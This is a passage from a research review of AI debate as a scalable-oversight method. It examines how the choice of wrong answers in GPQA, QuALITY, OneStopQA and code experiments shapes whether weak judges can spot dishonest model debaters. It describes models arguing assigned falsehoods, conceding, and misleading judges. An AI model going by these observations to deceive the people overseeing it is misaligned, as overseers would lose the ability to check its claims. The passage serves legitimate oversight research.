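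Debate's lead over consultancy is less impressive if judges do about as well alone as with debate, because consultancy has then probably made them less accurate. Part of the lead comes from dishonest consultants misleading judges, which an experimenter could avoid by leaving the consultant out.

On the tasks with a hidden source, debate did beat the unaided judge for every judge except Gemma 7B. These tasks included the version of GPQA where the debaters could read an explanation of the answer. The contrast suggests that debate helps most when the debaters can pass on information that the judge doesn't have, although the explanation also favoured the honest debater.

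### When the wrong option is a model's own mistake

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used wrong options that a strong model had already chosen. They asked two models to answer each question independently and kept the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This left 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 101 for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model then defended its own answer for five rounds.

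The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. Jiang and colleagues also tested double consultancy, which gives the judge both cases but no replies. Their GPQA results were as follows.

| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Debate, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 26.2% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
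| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma 3 4B | 22.8% | 45.2% | 46.8% | 43.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 39 to 46 points higher with debate than without it, mostly because debate left it fewer options. The unaided judge apparently chose among all four, where guessing gives 25%, while a debate leaves two, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 14 points above that 50% with one pair of debaters and 19 above it with the other. Gemma 3 4B did no better than guessing.

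Even those gains may not come entirely from the judges weighing the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 had the correct answer on 60.3% of its questions and Kimi K2 Thinking on 65.4%, so a judge who always sided with the stronger model would score nearly as well as GPT-4o-mini did. Jiang and colleagues removed this shortcut in the balanced sample by dropping questions at random until each model was right about half of the time. Debate accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower on the balanced sample in all four rows, as one would expect if the judges tended to favour the stronger model's arguments whichever answer it was defending. But the balanced samples contain only about 100 and 70 questions, so the margins of error are 10 points or more, and GPT-4o-mini's 56.5% could easily be chance.

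Debate and double consultancy differed by at most 3 points in every row, and double consultancy was ahead in one. Arnesen and colleagues found a similar result on QuALITY, where letting the debaters reply to each other added only 2 points. On both datasets, a model judge gained little from the replies once it had read a case for each answer.

Jiang and colleagues ran these debates mainly for comparison with their own proposal, disagreement resolution. The two models try to identify the exact point on which they differ, and either may switch to the other's answer. On GPQA, judges were right 66% to 77% of the time with this method. But the judge had little to do with it. Across the three datasets in the study, the two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their joint answer in all but two of 607 cases. The accuracy therefore depends on the following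 sum, in which the second term is close to zero:

accuracy ≈ share of questions where both models settle on the correct answer + (share where they still disagree × judge's accuracy on those)

In a debate, the models never change their answers, so the first term is zero and the outcome depends entirely on the judge. Disagreement resolution helps explain why the debates went as they did, but it is not evidence that a judge can tell good arguments from bad ones.

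### Why debate added so little

The wrong options may have been very convincing. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were free to change their answers, they settled on the wrong one for about a third of the GPQA questions. In each of these cases, one of the models had started with the correct answer and abandoned it. If a strong model abandons the correct answer for a wrong option, a much weaker judge will have trouble rejecting that option.

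But strong models also tend to disagree on hard questions, where the honest debater may struggle to explain the correct answer even when the wrong one is unremarkable. Jiang and colleagues did not run the same questions with a different wrong option, which would separate the effect of the distractor from that of the question's difficulty. Kenton and colleagues used random distractors and still found little or no benefit over the unaided judge. That result doesn't rule out distractors as a cause, because a weak distractor is also easier for the judge to reject alone, which leaves debate with less to add.

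The judge's prior knowledge explains some results better than others. It fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could answer many of the questions itself and did worse after reading a debate. Khan and colleagues had seen something similar in a few tests without hidden texts, where the judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues also tested language models that started with accurate beliefs, though not on GPQA. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). Debate can evidently either help or hurt a knowledgeable judge. Prior knowledge can't be what held back the judges in Jiang and colleagues' study, because those judges scored no better than guessing on their own.

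Weak debaters could also be responsible. An honest debater may not know why its assigned answer is correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84% of the closed tasks' questions correctly, but that average includes school mathematics, so its score on GPQA may well have been lower. On the questions it could not solve, both debaters would have been making up their arguments.

Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters of different strength, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-four selection. On closed tasks, the side with the correct answer had an advantage, but the judge's accuracy hardly changed with the debaters' skill. Choosing the best of four speeches didn't noticeably raise accuracy either. However, the debaters were all models from 2024 or earlier, and the main judge in this comparison was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had less need of their help. Jiang and colleagues' results are more informative,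 because their debaters clearly knew more than they got across. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct answer on about two thirds of the questions by talking to each other, but Gemma 3 4B picked it only half the time after watching them debate.

That suggests the judges can't verify the arguments, an explanation with the most support for the weakest judges. Gemma 3 4B gained nothing from debates that helped GPT-4o-mini, although both judges started near chance on the same questions. Jiang and colleagues also tried the older GPT-4 as a judge and found that, across their datasets, debate did better relative to disagreement resolution when the judge was stronger. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, reducing the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, though a judge who could follow a rebuttal should have gained something from the extra two rounds. Asking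 the judges to reason step by step before answering didn't help either, and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues offer a less discouraging version of this explanation. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so a model may be poor at judging debates because it has had little practice. If so, some training as a judge could help even if the model learned no more science, but they did not test this.

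*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds some evidence from programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge also sees the whole task. One model proposes a solution, and another, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, compared with a proposer arguing alone. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said.

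In one of the successful pairings, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%, so the size of the gap between debater and judge was not the obstacle. A critic can give an input on which a program fails, or point to a square that breaks the pattern in a puzzle solution, and the judge can check either without being able to solve the problem. The count of 400 children gives the judge a similar check in the genetics question. Neither GPQA study measured how often an honest debater can find such evidence for a question, which probably matters at least as much as how tempting the distractor is.

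### What near-perfect scores do to the test

GPQA was hard for the models in these experiments, but it no longer is for the best ones. Leading models released between December 2025 and April 2026 score 93% to 94%, according to developers' own figures listed in *GPQA Diamond*, a page in the directory There's An AI For That. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the software company Vellum, which reviewed the results table in the announcement. OpenAI has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

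A score of 96% on the 198 Diamond questions means about 8 mistakes. Recchia and colleagues marked 7 of the questions as unreliable, and Epoch AI's estimate is about twice that. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore be correct, with the error in the answer key, and a higher score could mean little more than matching the key more often.

If a model this strong judged a debate between two copies of itself, the debate could hardly help. With two options instead of four, the unaided judge would probably score above 96%, and any change after the debate would more likely be for the worse. A capability gap now requires a judge much weaker than the debaters.

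The judge must be too weak to answer the questions alone but strong enough to recognise a good objection. Gemma 3 4B apparently met only the first condition, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat better on both. As debaters improve, their arguments may rely on steps that such a judge can't follow, unless they also get better at explaining themselves. Before running any debates, researchers could test candidate judges on short scientific arguments that contain a known error.

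A stronger honest debater, one that can answer 96% of the questions, will nearly always know why its answer is correct, which was probably not true of Gemini 1.5 Pro. But an equally strong dishonest debater will nearly always know that the distractor it has to argue for is wrong. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained their debaters to be honest, which may have weakened the dishonest side and made debate look better than it is.

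Jiang and colleagues' method of finding wrong options will also stop working. It requires questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, and two models that each miss 8 Diamond questions can yield at most 16 of these, some of which would have doubtful answer keys. Researchers could still take wrong options from weaker models' mistakes and have strong models defend them, but a weak model's mistake may be easy for a strong opponent to refute.

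Choosing a different benchmark doesn't necessarily help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys. Jiang and colleagues included multiple-choice questions from the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, and debate did worse there than on GPQA. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy was 34.7% for one pair of debaters and 32.6% for the other, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The judge must have been rejecting both candidates on some questions or systematically preferring the wrong one.

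Human non-experts would still be suitable judges for GPQA, since even with web access they scored about 60 points below today's best models. Using them could also show whether the failures of Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o-mini are limited to small language models. This would be expensive because reading a debate would add to the half hour or more that non-experts already spent on each question.

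## Experiments with wrong answers built in other ways

Experimenters don't have to use the most tempting option in a dataset. They can ask the dishonest debater to defend an option that few readers choose, an option written to a fixed scheme, or a mistake that a language model made by itself. Each choice could change how plausible the wrong answer looks at the start, how much evidence supports it, how willing a model is to argue for it, and how certain the label is. There is some evidence on all three, but it comes from different tasks and measures, so most of what it implies about distractors is indirect. (The calculations in this section are simple arithmetic and do not come from the studies.)

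### Weak options and debaters that concede

A weak wrong answer can spoil a debate by leading the model defending it to concede. Khan and colleagues found this tendency in models defending wrong answers, and it was worse on datasets such as MMLU, where it can be very hard to construct a persuasive proof of a wrong answer. A model might introduce an error into its solution to reach its assigned answer, then admit the error.

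Khan and colleagues attribute concessions to RLHF, which rewards honesty. They found concessions rare on QuALITY, where a long story usually contains many quotations that make the best distractor look true. They did not compare the concession rate for the best distractor with the rates for the other two, so we don't know how much using it reduces concessions.

They give figures only for the effects of prompts. After they reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, it conceded on an extra 3% of the questions. Concessions were also more common when a second model criticised each draft, because a debater with a wrong answer might receive criticism it could not satisfy. Repeating the assigned answer, telling the debater explicitly not to concede, and letting it ignore criticism that would undermine its case all helped, but changing the prompts did not solve the problem on the less suitable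 datasets. Kenton and colleagues, who used random wrong options for most of their multiple-choice tasks, also had consultants remind themselves that it was important not to concede.

In the additive model, concessions narrowed debate's lead over consultancy, and the QuALITY results give some idea of how large the effect could be. On QuALITY, a GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. This example assumes that the judge was right with 94% of honest consultants and 14% of dishonest ones. If the dishonest side conceded in a fifth of sessions, and the judge always picked the correct answer when it did, accuracy would rise to 81% with debate and 63% with consultancy, reducing debate's lead from 22 points to 18. If the dishonest side conceded in half of sessions, the lead would fall to 12.5 points. An experiment with weak options could therefore report a smaller lead for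 debate simply because its consultants conceded.

A weak option also gives the dishonest debater less to quote, and the label is more likely to be correct because the option is less likely to be partly right. Its effect on the judge's starting belief is harder to predict, because an option that few people choose after skimming a story may still sound plausible to someone who hasn't seen it.

The random options used by Kenton and colleagues can't settle these questions for QuALITY, because for that dataset they reused 400 question pairs from Khan and colleagues, which already contained the best distractor. The two teams' similar results on QuALITY are therefore no evidence that debate would keep its lead if the wrong option were weaker.

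### Wrong options written to a fixed scheme

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, propose a scheme in which every wrong option has a specified relation to the passage. Each question has four options:

- A is correct, and the reader needs a particular part of the passage, called the critical span, to see why.
- B is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
- C draws on another part of the passage, called the distractor span, but does not answer the question.
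- D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

They used the scheme to write OneStopQA, a set of 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. One paragraph reports that Bolivia obtained an exemption from the 1961 Convention on Drugs, which controls international drugs policy, so that its indigenous people could chew coca leaves. Bolivia had argued that the convention conflicted with its new constitution. The question asks what the convention was for. In paraphrase, the options are

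- A: to set rules on drugs that apply across countries,
- B: to debate whether Bolivia's indigenous people may chew coca,
- C: to debate where the Bolivian constitution stands in law, and
- D: to arrange for countries to extradite drug traffickers.

A debater defending B could quote the sentence about the exemption, and one defending C could quote the sentence about the constitution. The paragraph contains nothing about extradition, so a debater defending D would have to rely on what drug treaties generally do.

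To test the scheme, Berzak and colleagues recorded how often people chose each option with and without the passage. They ran the same test on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they had trained on reading questions.

| Who answered | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with the passage | 80.7% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Laboratory participants with the passage | 95.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
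| RoBERTa with the passage | 86.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Crowd workers without the passage | 31.9% | 21.1% | 19.5% | 27.5% |
| RoBERTa without the passage | 37.2% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 23.9% |

With the passage available, B was the most common wrong answer and D the least common, as the scheme was designed to produce. When RoBERTa was given only the critical span, it chose C 0.6% of the time but still chose B 10.4% of the time. This confirms that B and C draw on different parts of the text.

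The answer labels were also reliable. Three people judged whether each question had exactly one correct answer, and all three said it did not for 3.4% of the OneStopQA questions they checked and 18.3% of those from RACE, the collection of school reading tests. An option can therefore misrepresent the critical span without making the answer ambiguous. Berzak and colleagues had tested each question on 32 people and revised those that caused problems, for example if more than 30% of people who had read the paragraph chose the same wrong option.

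People without the passage chose D more often than any other wrong option. If people chose between two options in the same ratio as they would when shown all four, their accuracy would be as follows.

| Wrong option kept | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 89% |
| C | 62% | 92% |
| D | 54% | 97% |

D would be the hardest option to reject before reading and the easiest to reject afterwards. A QuALITY distractor that both timed annotators and careful readers ignored could be like D. If so, using it instead of the best distractor would keep the naive baseline about the same, or even lower it, and leave the dishonest debater without quotations. A model would probably also concede more often when defending D than when defending B or C.

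Debate should have a larger advantage over consultancy with C than with B. A consultant defending B would probably have to quote the critical span, since B is a misreading of it, and the judge could notice the error. A consultant defending C can quote the other span and leave out the critical one, whereas in a debate the honest debater has a reason to quote it. Pashkov's remark about disturbances worked much like that other span, since the evidence about the invoice and the stolen car was elsewhere in the story.

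OneStopQA would be poorly suited to testing this. Its paragraphs average between 112 and 139 words, depending on difficulty level, so a debater allowed 150 words could quote most of a paragraph in one speech and remove the information gap between debater and judge. Writers could apply the scheme to QuALITY's stories instead, but many QuALITY questions ask for an interpretation of the whole story and have no single critical span.

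Kenton and colleagues used a cruder scheme for PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. The correct option was a valid chain of reasoning, and they made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in its statements. This leaves little doubt about which option is correct, but the judge still made mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 12 of the debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly and attributed 11 of them to the judge's logical errors. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw.

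Kenton and colleagues also read 12 failed debates on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit false answers that models have learned by imitating people. In six of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater found an interpretation that supported its answer. These counts don't show how common the problems are, because Kenton and colleagues chose only debates that had gone wrong. But they suggest that the label "wrong" is less certain for a popular falsehood than for a mechanical negation, because the falsehood can be true on some reading of the question.

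### Wrong options that a model prefers

A dishonest debater normally defends an assigned answer, which it may know to be wrong. When a model instead defends its own mistake, it should have no reason to concede and may already have an argument for the answer. The judge may also find the mistake harder to spot, since a stronger model has already made it.

The open protocols of Kenton and colleagues come close to this situation. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, does the same, and the other must oppose it. Kenton and colleagues already had sessions with models on both sides of every question, so they didn't run new ones. They selected the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own, and identified the protagonist in each debate in the same way. The wrong answers still came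 from the original tasks, but only those that Gemini 1.5 Pro had preferred to the correct answer counted as its mistakes.

Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden source, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of those with images. Judges usually agreed with it in open consultancy, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, they rejected its wrong choices much more often, but also rejected its correct ones somewhat more often.

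Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In an invented example, the consultant is right 88% of the time, and the judge accepts 97% of its correct answers and rejects 10% of its wrong ones, for an accuracy of 87%. In open debate, the debater's choice is also right 88% of the time, but the judge accepts 85% of the correct choices and rejects half of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81%. Open consultancy is more accurate overall even though its judge catches a much smaller share of the mistakes. On the tasks with a hidden source, open consultancy did give higher overall accuracy than open debate.

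Judges were less accurate with consultants defending their own mistakes than with consultants defending assigned wrong answers. Different instructions can't have caused this, because Kenton and colleagues selected the open sessions from the assigned ones. They think the questions that the model got wrong were harder than average. The wrong options may also have been more tempting, or the model may have argued better for answers it preferred. This selection method cannot separate these explanations. It also leaves few mistakes to study, roughly 46 on the tasks with a hidden source, 102 on the closed tasks and 37 on the task with images.

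For one of the closed tasks, based on school mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues took the wrong options from another model's mistakes. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem, then used one that gave the correct answer and one that did not. The wrong option was therefore a real mistake, but the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro had to defend it, and may have been less willing to do so if it saw the error.

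### Mistakes in code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* included experiments on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. These had no answer options, so the wrong answers were whatever mistakes the proposers made. The judge decided whether the proposer's solution was correct after hearing from the proposer and the critic in debate, or from the proposer alone in open consultancy.

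The researchers measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves nearly everything. They calculated an F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones, then averaged the two:

F1 for a class = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

macro-F1 = ½ × (F1 for correct solutions + F1 for incorrect solutions)

For the incorrect class, a hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution that the judge rejects, and a miss is an incorrect solution that the judge approves. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all 100 has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because the F1 for incorrect solutions is zero. A judge who approves 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the incorrect ones has 75% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 69%. Macro-F1 can therefore rise much more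 than accuracy for the same change in judgments, so gains in the two measures should not be compared directly.

The changes in macro-F1 for the five pairings of models were as follows.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate compared with open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler judge prompt |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
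| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for the first pairing, so the successful pairings gained about 7 to 16 points. In these pairings, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate, and rejected correct solutions about as often as without it. When the researchers tested a second consultant on the programming problems, it did not have the same effect as debate. Two consultants were no better than one for the first pairing and worse for the last.

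The judge's starting belief depended on which model was judging as well as on the mistake. Before reading any arguments, the Qwen and Gemini judges in the successful pairings approved too many solutions, while Claude Opus 4.5 approved too few.

The researchers say that for a pairing to succeed, the critic must be better than an unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the three successful pairings, judges checked the solution for themselves in 91% to 100% of the correct full-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B the figure fell from 67% to 53%.

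Both conditions were met in every successful pairing and neither was met in any unsuccessful one, so the experiments can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions may also reflect a general difference in capability, since the successful pairings used the most capable models.

Comparing these results with those on QuALITY or GPQA can't show whether a model's mistakes mislead judges more than human-written distractors do. The experiments included no human-written wrong answers to the same problems, and the judge assessed one solution instead of choosing between two. The consultant also defended its own solution, which made the baseline stronger than one in which half of the consultants must defend a wrong answer. The researchers caution that their conditions do not carry over cleanly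 to debates with assigned answers.

The critic's freedom to agree is perhaps the most important difference. A mistake plausible enough to fool both the proposer and the critic goes unchallenged, and most of the critics' errors were of this kind. In a debate with assigned answers, such as those on GPQA, one debater always has to oppose the wrong answer, even without knowing what is wrong with it. A more plausible mistake could therefore remove the opposition when the critic is free to agree, and make the opponent's job harder when answers are assigned.

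The labels are more reliable than in reading comprehension because they come from running tests or comparing a puzzle solution with a hidden answer. But tests can be faulty. When the researchers ran debates on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, the transcripts showed that some tests did not match the instructions.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep a QuALITY question and its correct answer and change only the wrong option. No experiment by Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues or Berzak and colleagues did this, nor did any in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

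Each question could have five versions. One would use the best distractor, and another would use the existing distractor that readers chose least often. Two more would use B and C options, which writers could produce for questions that have a suitable passage. The fifth would use a model's own mistake, collected by asking models the question without any options. Strong models now make few mistakes when they can read the whole story, so the experimenter might have to use weaker models or hide part of the text.

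Judges would see each version in a naive condition, a debate or a consultancy, with half the consultants honest and half dishonest. The debaters, their instructions and their speech lengths would stay the same. Fresh readers would check every new wrong option against the full story, without knowing which answer was marked correct.

The number of judgements needed in each condition follows from the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, that the experiment should be able to tell apart:

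n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 84% from 74% takes about 256 independent judgements per condition. Five versions under three conditions would therefore require 3,840 judgements. That is a lot, but Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements during their project.

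Repeated judgements of the same question are not fully independent. If the experiment used only 47 questions, each would need five or six judgements per condition, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the total needed per condition from 256 to about 370. Khan and colleagues found 200 questions suitable for human judges, and using those would reduce the problem because each question would need fewer judgements. Testing whether a different distractor changes the gap between debate and consultancy by 10 points would take nearly 500 judgements in each of the four groups.

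If judges did better against the weak option than against the best distractor, the other measurements could help explain why.

| Why the best distractor misleads judges | What should happen with the weak option |
|---|---|
| It looks right before any argument | Naive accuracy rises, and accuracy with debate and consultancy rises along with it |
| The story seems to support it | Naive accuracy stays about the same, but the dishonest side has fewer relevant quotations and judges believe it less often |
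| Models are more willing to defend it | Models concede more often, and the improvement largely disappears when people replace them as debaters and consultants |
| It is partly right | Fresh readers dispute fewer of the labels, and the improvement disappears once the disputed questions are left out |

Several of these could be true at once. Using human debaters, or models trained to argue for either answer, would be a better check on the effect of willingness than discarding the sessions with a concession. Models probably concede most often on the questions where the wrong answer is easiest to reject, so discarding those sessions would not isolate the effect.

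Khan and colleagues read every session of their human trials in which the judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per session. Intuition or prior beliefs misled the judge in only 5% of the failed debates and 3% of the failed consultancies. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, and in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. All of these questions used the best distractor. Given these causes, a weak distractor would probably improve accuracy more by depriving the dishonest side of evidence than by changing judges' initial beliefs.

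Comparing debate with consultancy would test the additive model's prediction that a weaker option widens debate's lead when judges start near even odds. If the lead narrowed instead and concessions became common, the most likely reason would be consultants giving up. If it narrowed without more concessions, human judges might be better than the model assumes at questioning a consultant with a weak case.

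If accuracy did not change, the choice of distractor might matter little. Alternatively, the distractors labelled best might not have been much more tempting than the weak ones, because QuALITY's labels rest on so few readers. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter could first show each question to 32 new timed readers, as many as Berzak and colleagues used in their pilot. An option that attracts 5% of readers would have an 81% chance of being chosen at least once, compared with 23% among QuALITY's five timed annotators.
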